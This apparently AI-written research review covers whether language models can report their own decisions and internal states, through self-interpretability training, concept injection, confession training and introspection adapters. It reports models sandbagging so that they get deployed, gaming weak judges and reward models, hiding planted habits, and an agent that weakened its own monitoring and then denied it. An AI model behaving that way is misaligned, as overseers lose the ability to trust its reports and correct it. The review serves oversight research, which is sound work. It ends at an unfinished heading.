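Instead of relying on whatever a model writes while it reasons, developers can train it to answer questions about its own decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that no one could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each character preferred the option o with the higher score:

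score(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ oᵢ

Here oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, and wᵢ is a random weight between −100 and 100. The models trained on 50 choices per character but never saw the weights. The researchers then used each model's choices to estimate the weights it was actually applying, and asked it in separate conversations to state them.

The stated weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Copies without the preference training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people like can't explain the result. After the models trained on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

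The skill also extended to choices that the researchers had not shaped. For 100 new characters and new kinds of choice, such as between breakfast cereals, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models had to rely on ordinary assumptions about what the characters would like, and those assumptions could produce both the choice and the report. The new choices also had the same form, two options with five attributes, so the study did not test whether the skill extends to decisions with a different form.

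Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the idea to the hint test. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change its answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Its predictions were entirely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to predict Qwen's behaviour, was right 58.1% of the time. All the hints had the same simple form, such as "Hint: A", so a model with this skill might still overlook a false statement in the middle of a maths problem.

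Another experiment tested whether such training carries over to unfamiliar material. Li and colleagues trained models to describe what single patterns in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B represent, then asked them to describe its complete internal states. They scored each description by how well the activity it implied correlated with the real activity. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 on its own states, Qwen3-8B scored 0.21 on those states, and Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.49. It is therefore hard to tell whether Llama-3.1-8B did well because it has privileged access to its own states or because similar models can describe each other. The same problem arose when models predicted their own behaviour.

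### Do the decision and the report share internal machinery?

A model can describe its decision correctly without drawing on the process that produced it, for instance if it learned the decision and the description separately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) proposes a way to tell when this happens. It calls a report grounded if the report arises from the process it describes, and it looks for parts of the network that contribute to both the decision and the report.

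The researchers repeated Plunkett's preference training on an open model, Qwen3-32B, and saved the model at two stages of training. At the earlier stage, its choices already correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At the later stage, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The preference information had also moved to earlier layers of the network. The researchers suggest that it had become available to mechanisms the model already used to put information into words.

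They then taught each version the preferences of new characters by training small add-ons to its weights, one per character. This gave them 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model they estimated how much every part of the add-on contributed to the choice, which gave a list of numbers a, and how much it contributed to the report, which gave a list b. The overlap between the two is

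similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the same parts contributed to both tasks in the same proportions, and 0 means the two patterns were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. To check that the overlap was real, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and ran the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

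The test works better for groups than for single models. Scores varied widely among the accurate reporters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.10 among the inaccurate ones. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, a random accurate reporter would outscore a random inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues therefore don't treat a low score as strong evidence that a report is inaccurate. Also, every accurate reporter came from the later version of the model and every inaccurate one from the earlier version, so other differences between the versions may have affected the scores.

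If the test does detect grounding, it could be useful on unusual inputs because nobody has to check the content of the report. A grounded report should change when an unusual input changes the preference behind the decision, whereas a separately learned report might not. Atkinson and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they used the same kind of well-formed choice throughout. Researchers could test it by altering the internal state directly, much as others insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model what it notices.

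## Can a model tell that its internal processing has been disturbed?

It is hard to check a model's reports about how a garbled file or a badly learned token affects it, because nobody knows exactly what such inputs do inside the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by disturbing a model's activations directly while leaving its text unchanged. They then know whether, where and how strongly the activations were disturbed, and the prompt contains no clue about it. A model that reliably reported such disturbances might also be able to warn an overseer when an unusual input disrupts its processing.

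### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic developed the best-known test, concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The first step is to make a vector for a concept, such as dust. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

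v = h(dust) − average of h(other words)

In a new conversation, a program adds this vector to the activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's normal output, and α is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detects one and what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

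An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection and named the right concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that has already mentioned it could infer the injection from its own words. With injection at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

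That record is impressive, but 100 trials are too few to judge an alarm for rare events, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unusual, and a model detects them as often as Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts. It would raise 20 correct alarms and, at a 3% false-alarm rate, nearly 300 false ones.

### What happens as the disturbance grows

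At low injection strengths, Opus 4.1 usually said that it detected nothing. It was best at detecting injected concepts at strengths of 2 and 4. At higher strengths, it wrote about the concept instead of reporting that it had detected one. For example, when Lindsey injected "vegetables", the model just wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, it often produced garbled text.

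Detection therefore failed when the disturbance was largest, though partly by definition, because only coherent answers could count. A fluent denial is harder to catch than garbled text, which at least shows that something is wrong. When Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, the model said that it detected no injected thought, then added that the ocean remained calm. An injection can also change what a model says about its own words. Opus 4.1 normally disowned the word "bread" when someone had inserted it into its reply, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread beforehand.

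In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found that models got better at detecting disturbances as the strength increased, up to the highest strength used. They disturbed eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters while each processed a single sentence, then asked whether there had been a disturbance. The model had to answer yes or no immediately. The disturbances were random and had no meaning. Dropout sets each number in an activation to zero with probability p and divides the remaining numbers by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each number.

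No model answered yes for more than 12.6% of undisturbed sentences. At the strongest settings, most models answered yes at least 66.0% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did worse.

The two results are compatible, because Fornasiere and colleagues' experiment made detection easier. They kept the disturbance weak enough that a model still got at least 95% of very simple questions right, such as which of two sentences was about animals. They also disturbed only the sentence, so the model processed the question and produced its answer normally, whereas Lindsey's injection continued while the model was answering. A model may be able to report a strong disturbance in one passage but not one that continues while it is answering.

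Models were better at locating the disturbance. When the researchers showed them two sentences and disturbed the processing of one, every model picked the right sentence at least about 80% of the time if the disturbance was strong enough, and most made no errors. Naming the kind of disturbance was much harder, and accuracy depended on how the options were worded. At the strongest noise, Qwen3-32B correctly chose "noise" over "dropout" only 14.5% of the time, but chose "jitter" over "masking" 86.7% of the time.

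### Could the disturbance just make the model say yes?

A disturbance might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in small models by asking them, during an injection, questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Stronger injections increased the models' bias towards yes but not their ability to detect an injection. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) makes the same objection to yes-or-no tests in general.

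This bias does not explain all the positive results. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, injections did not make it say yes more often. In a similar check by Fornasiere and colleagues, no model said yes more than 17.1% of the time, far too rarely to explain a rate of 95.9%.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports further evidence from Gemma 3 27B against the simplest version of the objection. If an injection worked only by pushing the activations in a direction that means yes, pushing them the opposite way should not also produce a yes. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors in each direction. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection in both directions.

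Success still varies between models in ways that size does not explain. The LessWrong post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, though other researchers got the smaller Llama 3.1 70B to detect injections.

### Models whose reports were at chance

The largest negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave the models the same ordinary benchmark questions with and without altering one part of their computation, and asked whether anything had changed. No model told the two conditions apart better than chance. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was 0.5007.

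That figure is very precise, but it comes from only two models. In a smaller experiment with all eight, those two hardly varied their answers. Qwen2.5-7B always reported no change, while Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of unaltered ones. There is less evidence on the other six models, because the smaller experiment produced only 508 usable pairs in total.

One of its controls also suggests that the models could detect some kinds of disturbance more readily than others. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 6.7% of trials with the main alteration, 4.5% of unaltered trials, and 38.0% of trials in which Ferrara pushed its activations in a random direction. Seven of the eight models reported a change more often after a random push than after the main alteration. These rates come from unpaired trials, so they are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

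The two models that Ferrara examined more closely contained information about whether a trial had been altered. A probe distinguished altered from unaltered trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, and made no errors on the test trials at later layers. After Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen to report one class of alteration, it correctly classified all 100 trials altered with directions that were not in its training, and all 100 unaltered trials.

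The ordinary Qwen model's stated confidence reflected some of this information. The model always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.620 when something had changed and 0.858 when nothing had. Using this confidence to detect changes gave an AUROC of 0.647. An overseer who looked only at the answers would have missed this signal, though it was too weak to identify individual cases reliably.

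*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected representation of pain. The injection changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it in the activations where the model formed its answer. But the model's reports exceeded those in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

A model can detect that its processing has been disturbed without correctly identifying the disturbance. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B was best at detecting an injected concept when they injected it into the middle layers, while naming the concept got easier towards the last layers. At injection strength 2, the model detected 10.8% of injections but detected and correctly named only 4.6%, so it failed to name the right concept in more than half of the injections it detected.

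Lindsey also injected random vectors. Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought for 9 out of 100, and only when the vectors were as large as a concept vector at strength 8. It said the thoughts were about things such as mirrors or Pennsylvania, with no visible pattern. In these cases, the model may have detected a real disturbance even though it probably made up the content.

Naming the right concept is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Adding a vector for bread to a model's activations makes the model more likely to write "bread", so once it has reported a disturbance, it may name the concept without having recognised it. An overseer could still use the report to send an input for review, but should not use the model's explanation to decide what the reviewer looks for.

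### Is the model sensing its own state or just something odd?

In Lindsey's test, the model is in an unusual state in every trial with an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the injection from the unusual state by adding trials in which they made only the text strange and did not alter the model's activations. For example, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and had to bring it up in every reply.

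When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. Even with "manipulated prompt" as a third choice, they could not tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama was near chance and favoured "injected thought", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also detected injections in the two-choice test but failed the three-choice one.

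Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the positive results. They point out that a rule printing "my activations were altered" whenever a signal exceeded some size would pass the original test without representing anything about its own state.

They also re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Simple classifiers using only the initial representations of the input words did at least as well as the models. When the labels were unrelated to the text's meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. So the models could have succeeded in the original experiments by learning about the text, without privileged access to their own activations.

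Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the change causes the report through internal processing and the report is not a direct translation of the change into words. This disagreement matters less to an overseer who wants to find unusual inputs, because a general sense that something is odd would help. But a prompt about an obsession with sushi is easy to recognise as strange by reading it, so these trials do not show that a model would notice an oddity that reading the text did not reveal.

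### Why a model may have the information but not report it

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B arrives at its answer. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of internal features each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance. Together they suppress a smaller set of features in later layers, which the researchers call gates. The gates promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. The model reports an injection when the disturbance suppresses this default "no" enough. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their undisturbed values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

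Training creates much of this default. Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, Olmo 3.1 32B, preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, reduced false alarms to almost zero while leaving some correct detections. Training a model to refuse may also make it deny injections too often. When the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

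The prompt can also affect whether a model reports a disturbance. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered that there had been no injection, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier internal states, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A denial is therefore poor evidence that a model has no information about a disturbance.

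Zou and colleagues separated detection from location more directly. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". The table gives the average accuracy over six ways of labelling the positions.

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
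| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The researchers chose concepts that the models located well, so accuracy would probably be lower for concepts in general. The labels also mattered a great deal. When the digits were shuffled, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible for these reports. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. When the researchers reset the first group to its undisturbed state, the model tended to answer "none" even when the later heads still carried the location. So the model can have the information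 needed for a correct report and still report no disturbance.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked the same gap through the training of OLMo 3 32B. They disturbed one of nine sentences and compared how often the model and a probe of its activations correctly identified which one. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of the training that precedes chat training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The location was therefore easy to read from the activations long before the model learned to report it.

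Accuracy depended heavily on where the researchers applied the disturbance. The finished model scored 89.6% when it was at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was at the seventh. A probe could also locate the disturbance 37.2% of the time in an untrained network, where chance was about 11%. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model may succeed at this test because the disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so success is weak evidence that the model can report other parts of its processing.

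Before chat training, their model could locate a disturbance, but Macar's models could not detect one. Locating a disturbance only requires comparing sentences to choose the most disturbed one, while answering yes or no also requires a threshold for how much disturbance is enough to report. In Fornasiere's experiments, for example, Olmo 3.1 32B located disturbances accurately but rarely said yes when asked whether there had been one. Preference training had made it more reluctant to say yes without making it less sensitive to disturbances. An overseer monitoring a new deployment usually needs the yes-or-no answer, because there may be no undisturbed copy to compare with.

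### Do unusual inputs disturb a model in the same way?

An injection makes a model's activations inconsistent with its text, and Macar and colleagues suggest that the model has to recognise this inconsistency to detect the injection. An unusual input need not create one, because the model computes its activations from that input as usual. When a model mistakes Paris, Texas, for the French capital, its activations are consistent with its reading of the question, so even a model that was excellent at detecting injections could miss the mistake.

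Disturbances may also differ in size and kind. Rubin and colleagues added vectors four times as large as a typical activation. In Zou's experiments, models did worse than chance at locating random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, whereas the models in Fornasiere's experiments easily detected random noise that affected every layer and every word of a sentence. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs often made a network's internal signals smaller, which is quite unlike adding a strong concept. We therefore can't assume that a detection rate for one kind of disturbance applies to another.

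Most of these experiments also warned the model that something might happen to it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested it had recognised the concept. Macar and colleagues also got fewer detections and more false alarms when they left out the warning. An overseer could add a warning to every prompt, but would then need to measure the false alarms it caused on ordinary inputs.

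Lindsey acknowledges that concept injection puts models in an unnatural setting, and Rubin and colleagues give a similar warning about the disturbances they used. Badly learned tokens offer a more natural test because they reach the model through ordinary text. An experimenter could ask a model whether anything was unusual about its processing of badly learned and well-learned tokens, then give the same text to a second model that handles all of them normally. If only the first model reported something unusual, and only for the badly learned tokens, it would probably be responding to its own processing rather than to something visible in the text.

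## Do models trained to report their own misbehaviour miss the unforeseen cases?

Some models in the injection experiments carried information about a disturbance but denied that anything had happened. Developers have tried to close this kind of gap by training models to report more of the information they carry. Confession training makes a model report where its last answer fell short, while an introspection adapter makes it describe habits it learned in training. On an unusual input, either kind of report may have to describe a failure that the training's designers didn't foresee.

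### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report on its own answers. After the model answers the user as usual, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. There, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

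A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score is used to train only the confession and never affects the reward for the main answer. So a model that cheats on a coding test and then admits it keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets another for the admission. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions 25% of the time and ordinary tasks the rest.

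The judge that scores confessions has no label for whether the model broke an instruction. With such a label, developers could penalise the violation directly. The method relies on the judge rating a true, well-supported account as more convincing than an invented one.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model got the lengths wrong but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which can fool a judge that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

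OpenAI used this task to check whether a model would also learn to deceive the judge that graded its confessions. It trained the model's main answers and its confessions against the same weak judge. As the model learned to exploit that judge, the judge got worse at spotting wrong sentence lengths in the main answers. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

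### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI then tested the model on tasks unlike its training data that were designed to provoke hallucinations, cheating and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it did nothing wrong. With K tests, the average is

unconfessed violations = (1/K) Σₖ vₖ × (1 − cₖ)

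where vₖ is how often the model broke the rules in test k, and cₖ is the share of those violations that it confessed.

A low figure can therefore mean that the model confesses reliably or that it rarely misbehaves. Suppose it breaks the rules in 2% of cases in one test and never confesses. In another test, it breaks them in 50% of cases and confesses to 90% of those violations. Unconfessed violations then make up 2% of cases in the first test and 5% in the second, for an average of 3.5%. The first test looks better even though the model never confessed in it.

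To judge whether the absence of a confession is reassuring, an overseer needs to know how often the model confesses when it has misbehaved. Particle News' *openai tests confession channel to get ai models to admit misbehavior* gives an average of 74.3%, so the model failed to confess about a quarter of the time. The rate varied between tests. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 tests, and eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* gives a rate of nearly 90% in some tests of hacking.

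Across five hallucination tests, the model also falsely reported a hallucination in 11% of cases, erring on the side of caution.

### An honest confession can still be wrong

OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. The company presents this as good news because it found little sign of deliberate concealment. But one would expect a model to be confused by unusual inputs.

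The model writes the report's list of instructions itself, based on its own reading of the request. If it has mistaken Paris, Texas, for the French capital, it will list "give the population of the French capital" as the objective, check its answer against that, and report full compliance. The report's section on ambiguities would help only if the model had noticed that the request could be read two ways. A model that invents the contents of a missing scan has the same problem, because it will assess its diagnosis as if there had been a scan.

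In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a model might be honest about the questions developers ask but not about those they "did not know to ask for". They suggest that a model's written reasoning, which has a less rigid format, may better reveal problems nobody anticipated.

They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, it was often unsure whether it had before the training, but afterwards it was more likely to name the misbehaviour as the reason it had failed an objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model learned that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so in order to be deployed. An overseer might therefore take the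 wrong answers for ordinary errors.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to honesty. OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions in the model's reports and found none before or after confession training, so the training may have only made the reports more thorough. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but not necessarily reasons to hide it, so they provide limited evidence about what it would do if it could gain from lying. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it to the user.

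Some evidence suggests that training a model to make one kind of admission carries over to others. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained a model on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. When questioned, the model also revealed hidden objectives that the researchers had given it for more complex tasks, even when they had told it to keep them secret. Detection was nearly perfect, compared with almost zero without the training. But the objectives were written in the system prompt, so the model could already read what it had to disclose. The experiment shows that training can overcome an instruction to conceal, but it didn't test whether training helps when a model doesn't know that it has failed.

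### A small replication, and confessions under a jailbreak

An independent replication with the open model Qwen3-8B supports the idea that models fail to confess because they fail to check their work. The model had to write five sentences of alternating lengths and usually got the lengths wrong. Telling models of several sizes to number every word before confessing removed most of the false confessions, so the models could report the failure once they had looked for it. But nobody would know which check to request for an unforeseen failure.

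The effect of jailbreaks on confessions is harder to assess. OpenAI's tests included some on resisting jailbreaks, but the clearest remark about this effect is a caution, reported by Particle News, that confessions may miss failures a jailbreak causes. A model that has accepted an attacker's instructions as legitimate may list them among the objectives it was supposed to meet. The model has to judge its answer using a conversation the attacker helped to write, as it does when an attacker has started a harmful reply.

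The replication tested outside pressure by adding different system prompts before the task. The model's confessions stayed about as honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against it. When the prompt ordered the model to always claim full compliance, honest confessions fell to about 3% of failed answers, and further confession training didn't help.

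Each version of the model gave 64 test answers, so 3% is only about two, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The result may not extend to most jailbreaks or to larger models, because the model obeyed a direct order about the confession, whereas most jailbreaks concern the main task, and companies train larger models to resist attempts to override their instructions. The replication also rewarded confessions using a program that counted the words, so it could not test OpenAI's assumption that honesty emerges when the judge is fallible.

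### Is honesty the easiest course when the judge can't check?

Barak and colleagues argue that a model will learn to confess because telling the truth takes less effort than constructing a convincing lie. Let a be the probability that the judge rewards an honest admission, and b the probability that it rewards a false claim of compliance. Honesty earns more on average whenever

a > b

This can hold even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Cheating is then the better strategy for the main answer. In the confession, the model may again have a 50% chance of getting away with a lie, but it can prove that it cheated by pointing to the relevant line of code. If the judge accepts that proof more than half the time, confessing is the better strategy. Barak and colleagues add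 that checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

Critics object that this reasoning works for obvious cheating but not for subtle problems. Suppose a model tampers with a measurement so cleverly that the judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding a true account of the tampering. A confession that mentions only minor faults will then succeed 99.9% of the time and a full confession 95% of the time, so training would favour the incomplete one. The claim that nothing serious went wrong is also as hard to check as the original answer, because it gives the judge no specific fault to verify. A confessing model therefore has the same incentive as the reporter that learns to predict what people would believe.

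OpenAI's researchers have replied that a model can't predict perfectly which omissions the judge will miss, so a full confession is safer. They can give the judge more computing time than the model, and penalise omissions heavily. Another proposal is to create training tasks with loopholes that the developers know about, so that the judge can reward a model for admitting to cheating that would otherwise be very hard to detect. This wouldn't show whether the habit of confessing extends to loopholes the developers don't know about.

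The word-count experiment shows that training can favour honest reports when a is close to 1, since a wrong sentence length is easy to verify once the model points it out. It doesn't settle whether honesty is still favoured when misbehaviour is harder to verify. Unusual inputs can raise b even if the model isn't clever, because the judge may make the same mistake as the model. For example, a judge that cannot decode a garbled request is unlikely to catch a model that claims to have decoded it but answers something else. If the judge rewards that report, training makes such false claims more likely, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

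### What happens to admissions that nobody rewards

Confession training at least rewards admissions directly, whereas many developers train models only on whether an answer is right. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) show in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that this can affect a model's reports of failure. They taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to say when it had failed at an arithmetic puzzle. They then ran the same further training 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions.

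The models solved a similar share of puzzles in every run, between 34.0% and 49.0%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. In the most extreme test, the researchers resumed training from the same half-trained model ten times, changing only the random sampling. The ten resulting models admitted between 11.2% and 88.0% of their failures. A developer who tested one version for honest reporting could therefore learn very little about the next, even if both were equally good at the task.

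Inserting the blank line that usually came before a report made a model's reports more consistent and its admissions more frequent. Telling the model that its attempt had failed did not make its reports more consistent. This suggests that some models stayed silent because they lacked a cue to start the report, not because they lacked evidence that they had failed, although the experiment could not show whether they had recognised the failure themselves.

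Feng and colleagues found the same instability in a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use it, the models in 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This supports training models explicitly to report failures, as OpenAI did, at least for failures that developers can specify. Most of the models were small, but the researchers also saw large variation in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose task performance also varied more.

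### Teaching many models to describe their habits

A confession is about a particular answer, so an overseer has to encounter the unusual input before the model can confess to mishandling it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to describe their general habits, including those that appear only on certain inputs. If this worked reliably, a model that introduces errors when asked to fix spelling could warn of this before anyone made such a request.

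They started with one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and made hundreds of copies. They fine-tuned each copy to have a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. Next they trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make every copy describe its own habit. If M is the base model, Δᵢ is the change that plants habit i, and A is the adapter, the first stage of training minimises

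loss(A) = −average of log p(yᵢ | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

where x is a question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and yᵢ is a correct description of the habit. Only A changes during this stage. The second stage trains the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones. An auditor can then attach the finished adapter to another copy of M whose habits are unknown.

The adapter has a practical advantage over confession training, which changes the weights the model uses for ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that in a similar design, an add-on that is switched off while the model answers cannot affect those answers. This avoids the problem Nguyen and colleagues found, where training models to disown harmful replies made most of the models easier to attack.

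Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapters on models that other researchers had designed, or that used methods not included in the adapters' training. Some of these models had also been trained to deny their habits.

| Models tested | What they hid | Result with an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models from AuditBench, a test for auditing tools | One of 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation | An auditing agent identified the behaviour 59% of the time |
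| 9 models open to a cipher attack | Answering harmful requests that arrive in a cipher | Identified 57.8% of the time, without mention of the cipher |
| 1 model that exploits reward models | 52 habits that serve one goal | Admitted 16 habits but never the goal |
| 2 sandbagging models | Deliberate underperformance | 33.0% of replies claimed something similar |

The AuditBench result was the best of any tool tested, and the next best scored 53%. Allowing several guesses raised these success rates. The auditing agent could make ten guesses about each model, and the researchers allowed five for each cipher model. Individual replies from the cipher models were right only 7% to 28% of the time.

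An auditor reading the cipher models' reports would learn that the models had lost their tendency to refuse, but not which inputs caused them to comply. Shenoy and colleagues note that the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages, so the models had never learned to produce them.

### New habits described in old terms

The drop in performance on unfamiliar kinds of habit is clearest in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. When trained on seven categories of habit, the adapter correctly described 64.4% of new habits from those categories, but only about 10% of the behaviours in AuditBench, which were of different kinds. The AuditBench rate rose from 1.9% with one training category to 10.0% with five, but adding two more brought no improvement.

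Larger models may do better. In one set of experiments with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, adapters correctly described about 41% of one group of AuditBench behaviours when their training had not included harmless role-play, and about 26% when it had. Seeing so many harmless habits may have made the adapters less likely to report a harmful one. A developer's expectations about which habits are worth including can therefore affect what the adapter later reports.

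The sandbagging models show how a report can be partly right. With the adapter attached, they often reported that they would answer questions on some subject incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password. Sandbagging had taken that form in the adapter's training, but these models did not behave that way. The adapter seems to have detected some sign of deliberate underperformance and described it in the only terms it had learned. Shenoy and colleagues caution that it may instead have responded to some unrelated similarity between these models and the ones used in its training.

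The model also reported habits less often when they were already in the base model. When the researchers added a habit after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% or 26% of replies, depending on the habit. When the same habit had been in the base model from the start, the rates were 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, the rates were zero, so some ability to report habits carried over even though the adapter had never been trained on reporting that one. This case is closer to a developer's situation, because the developer may not know which habits the base model has.

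These tests cover only habits that training deliberately reinforced, not accidental failures such as misreading a badly learned token. Nobody trained the model to misread the token, so there may be no stored habit for the adapter to describe.

### Confessions to things that never happened

Shenoy and colleagues report that adapters also produce many false reports. With an adapter attached, a model without a planted habit tends to describe habits from the adapter's training data, especially if it is the original base model. On AuditBench models that did not sandbag, 15.8% of replies still claimed something like sandbagging. That is nearly half the rate for models that did sandbag, so a single such claim is weak evidence that a model sandbags.

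Part of the problem may come from the base model. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about AuditBench behaviours it had never been trained to have. For four of them, including inventing citations and promoting itself, the model falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20.0% of answers. The rates for two Qwen models were between 0% and 2.5%.

False confessions can be specific. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted quirk confessed to goals such as maximising engagement and collecting data, and the details depended largely on how the researchers worded the question. So a detailed confession doesn't prove that a model has the quirk it describes. An auditor would need to put the same questions to comparable models known to lack the quirk, but Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models based on Llama 70B as controls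 for their sandbagging test.

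## Is an outside detector better than asking the model?

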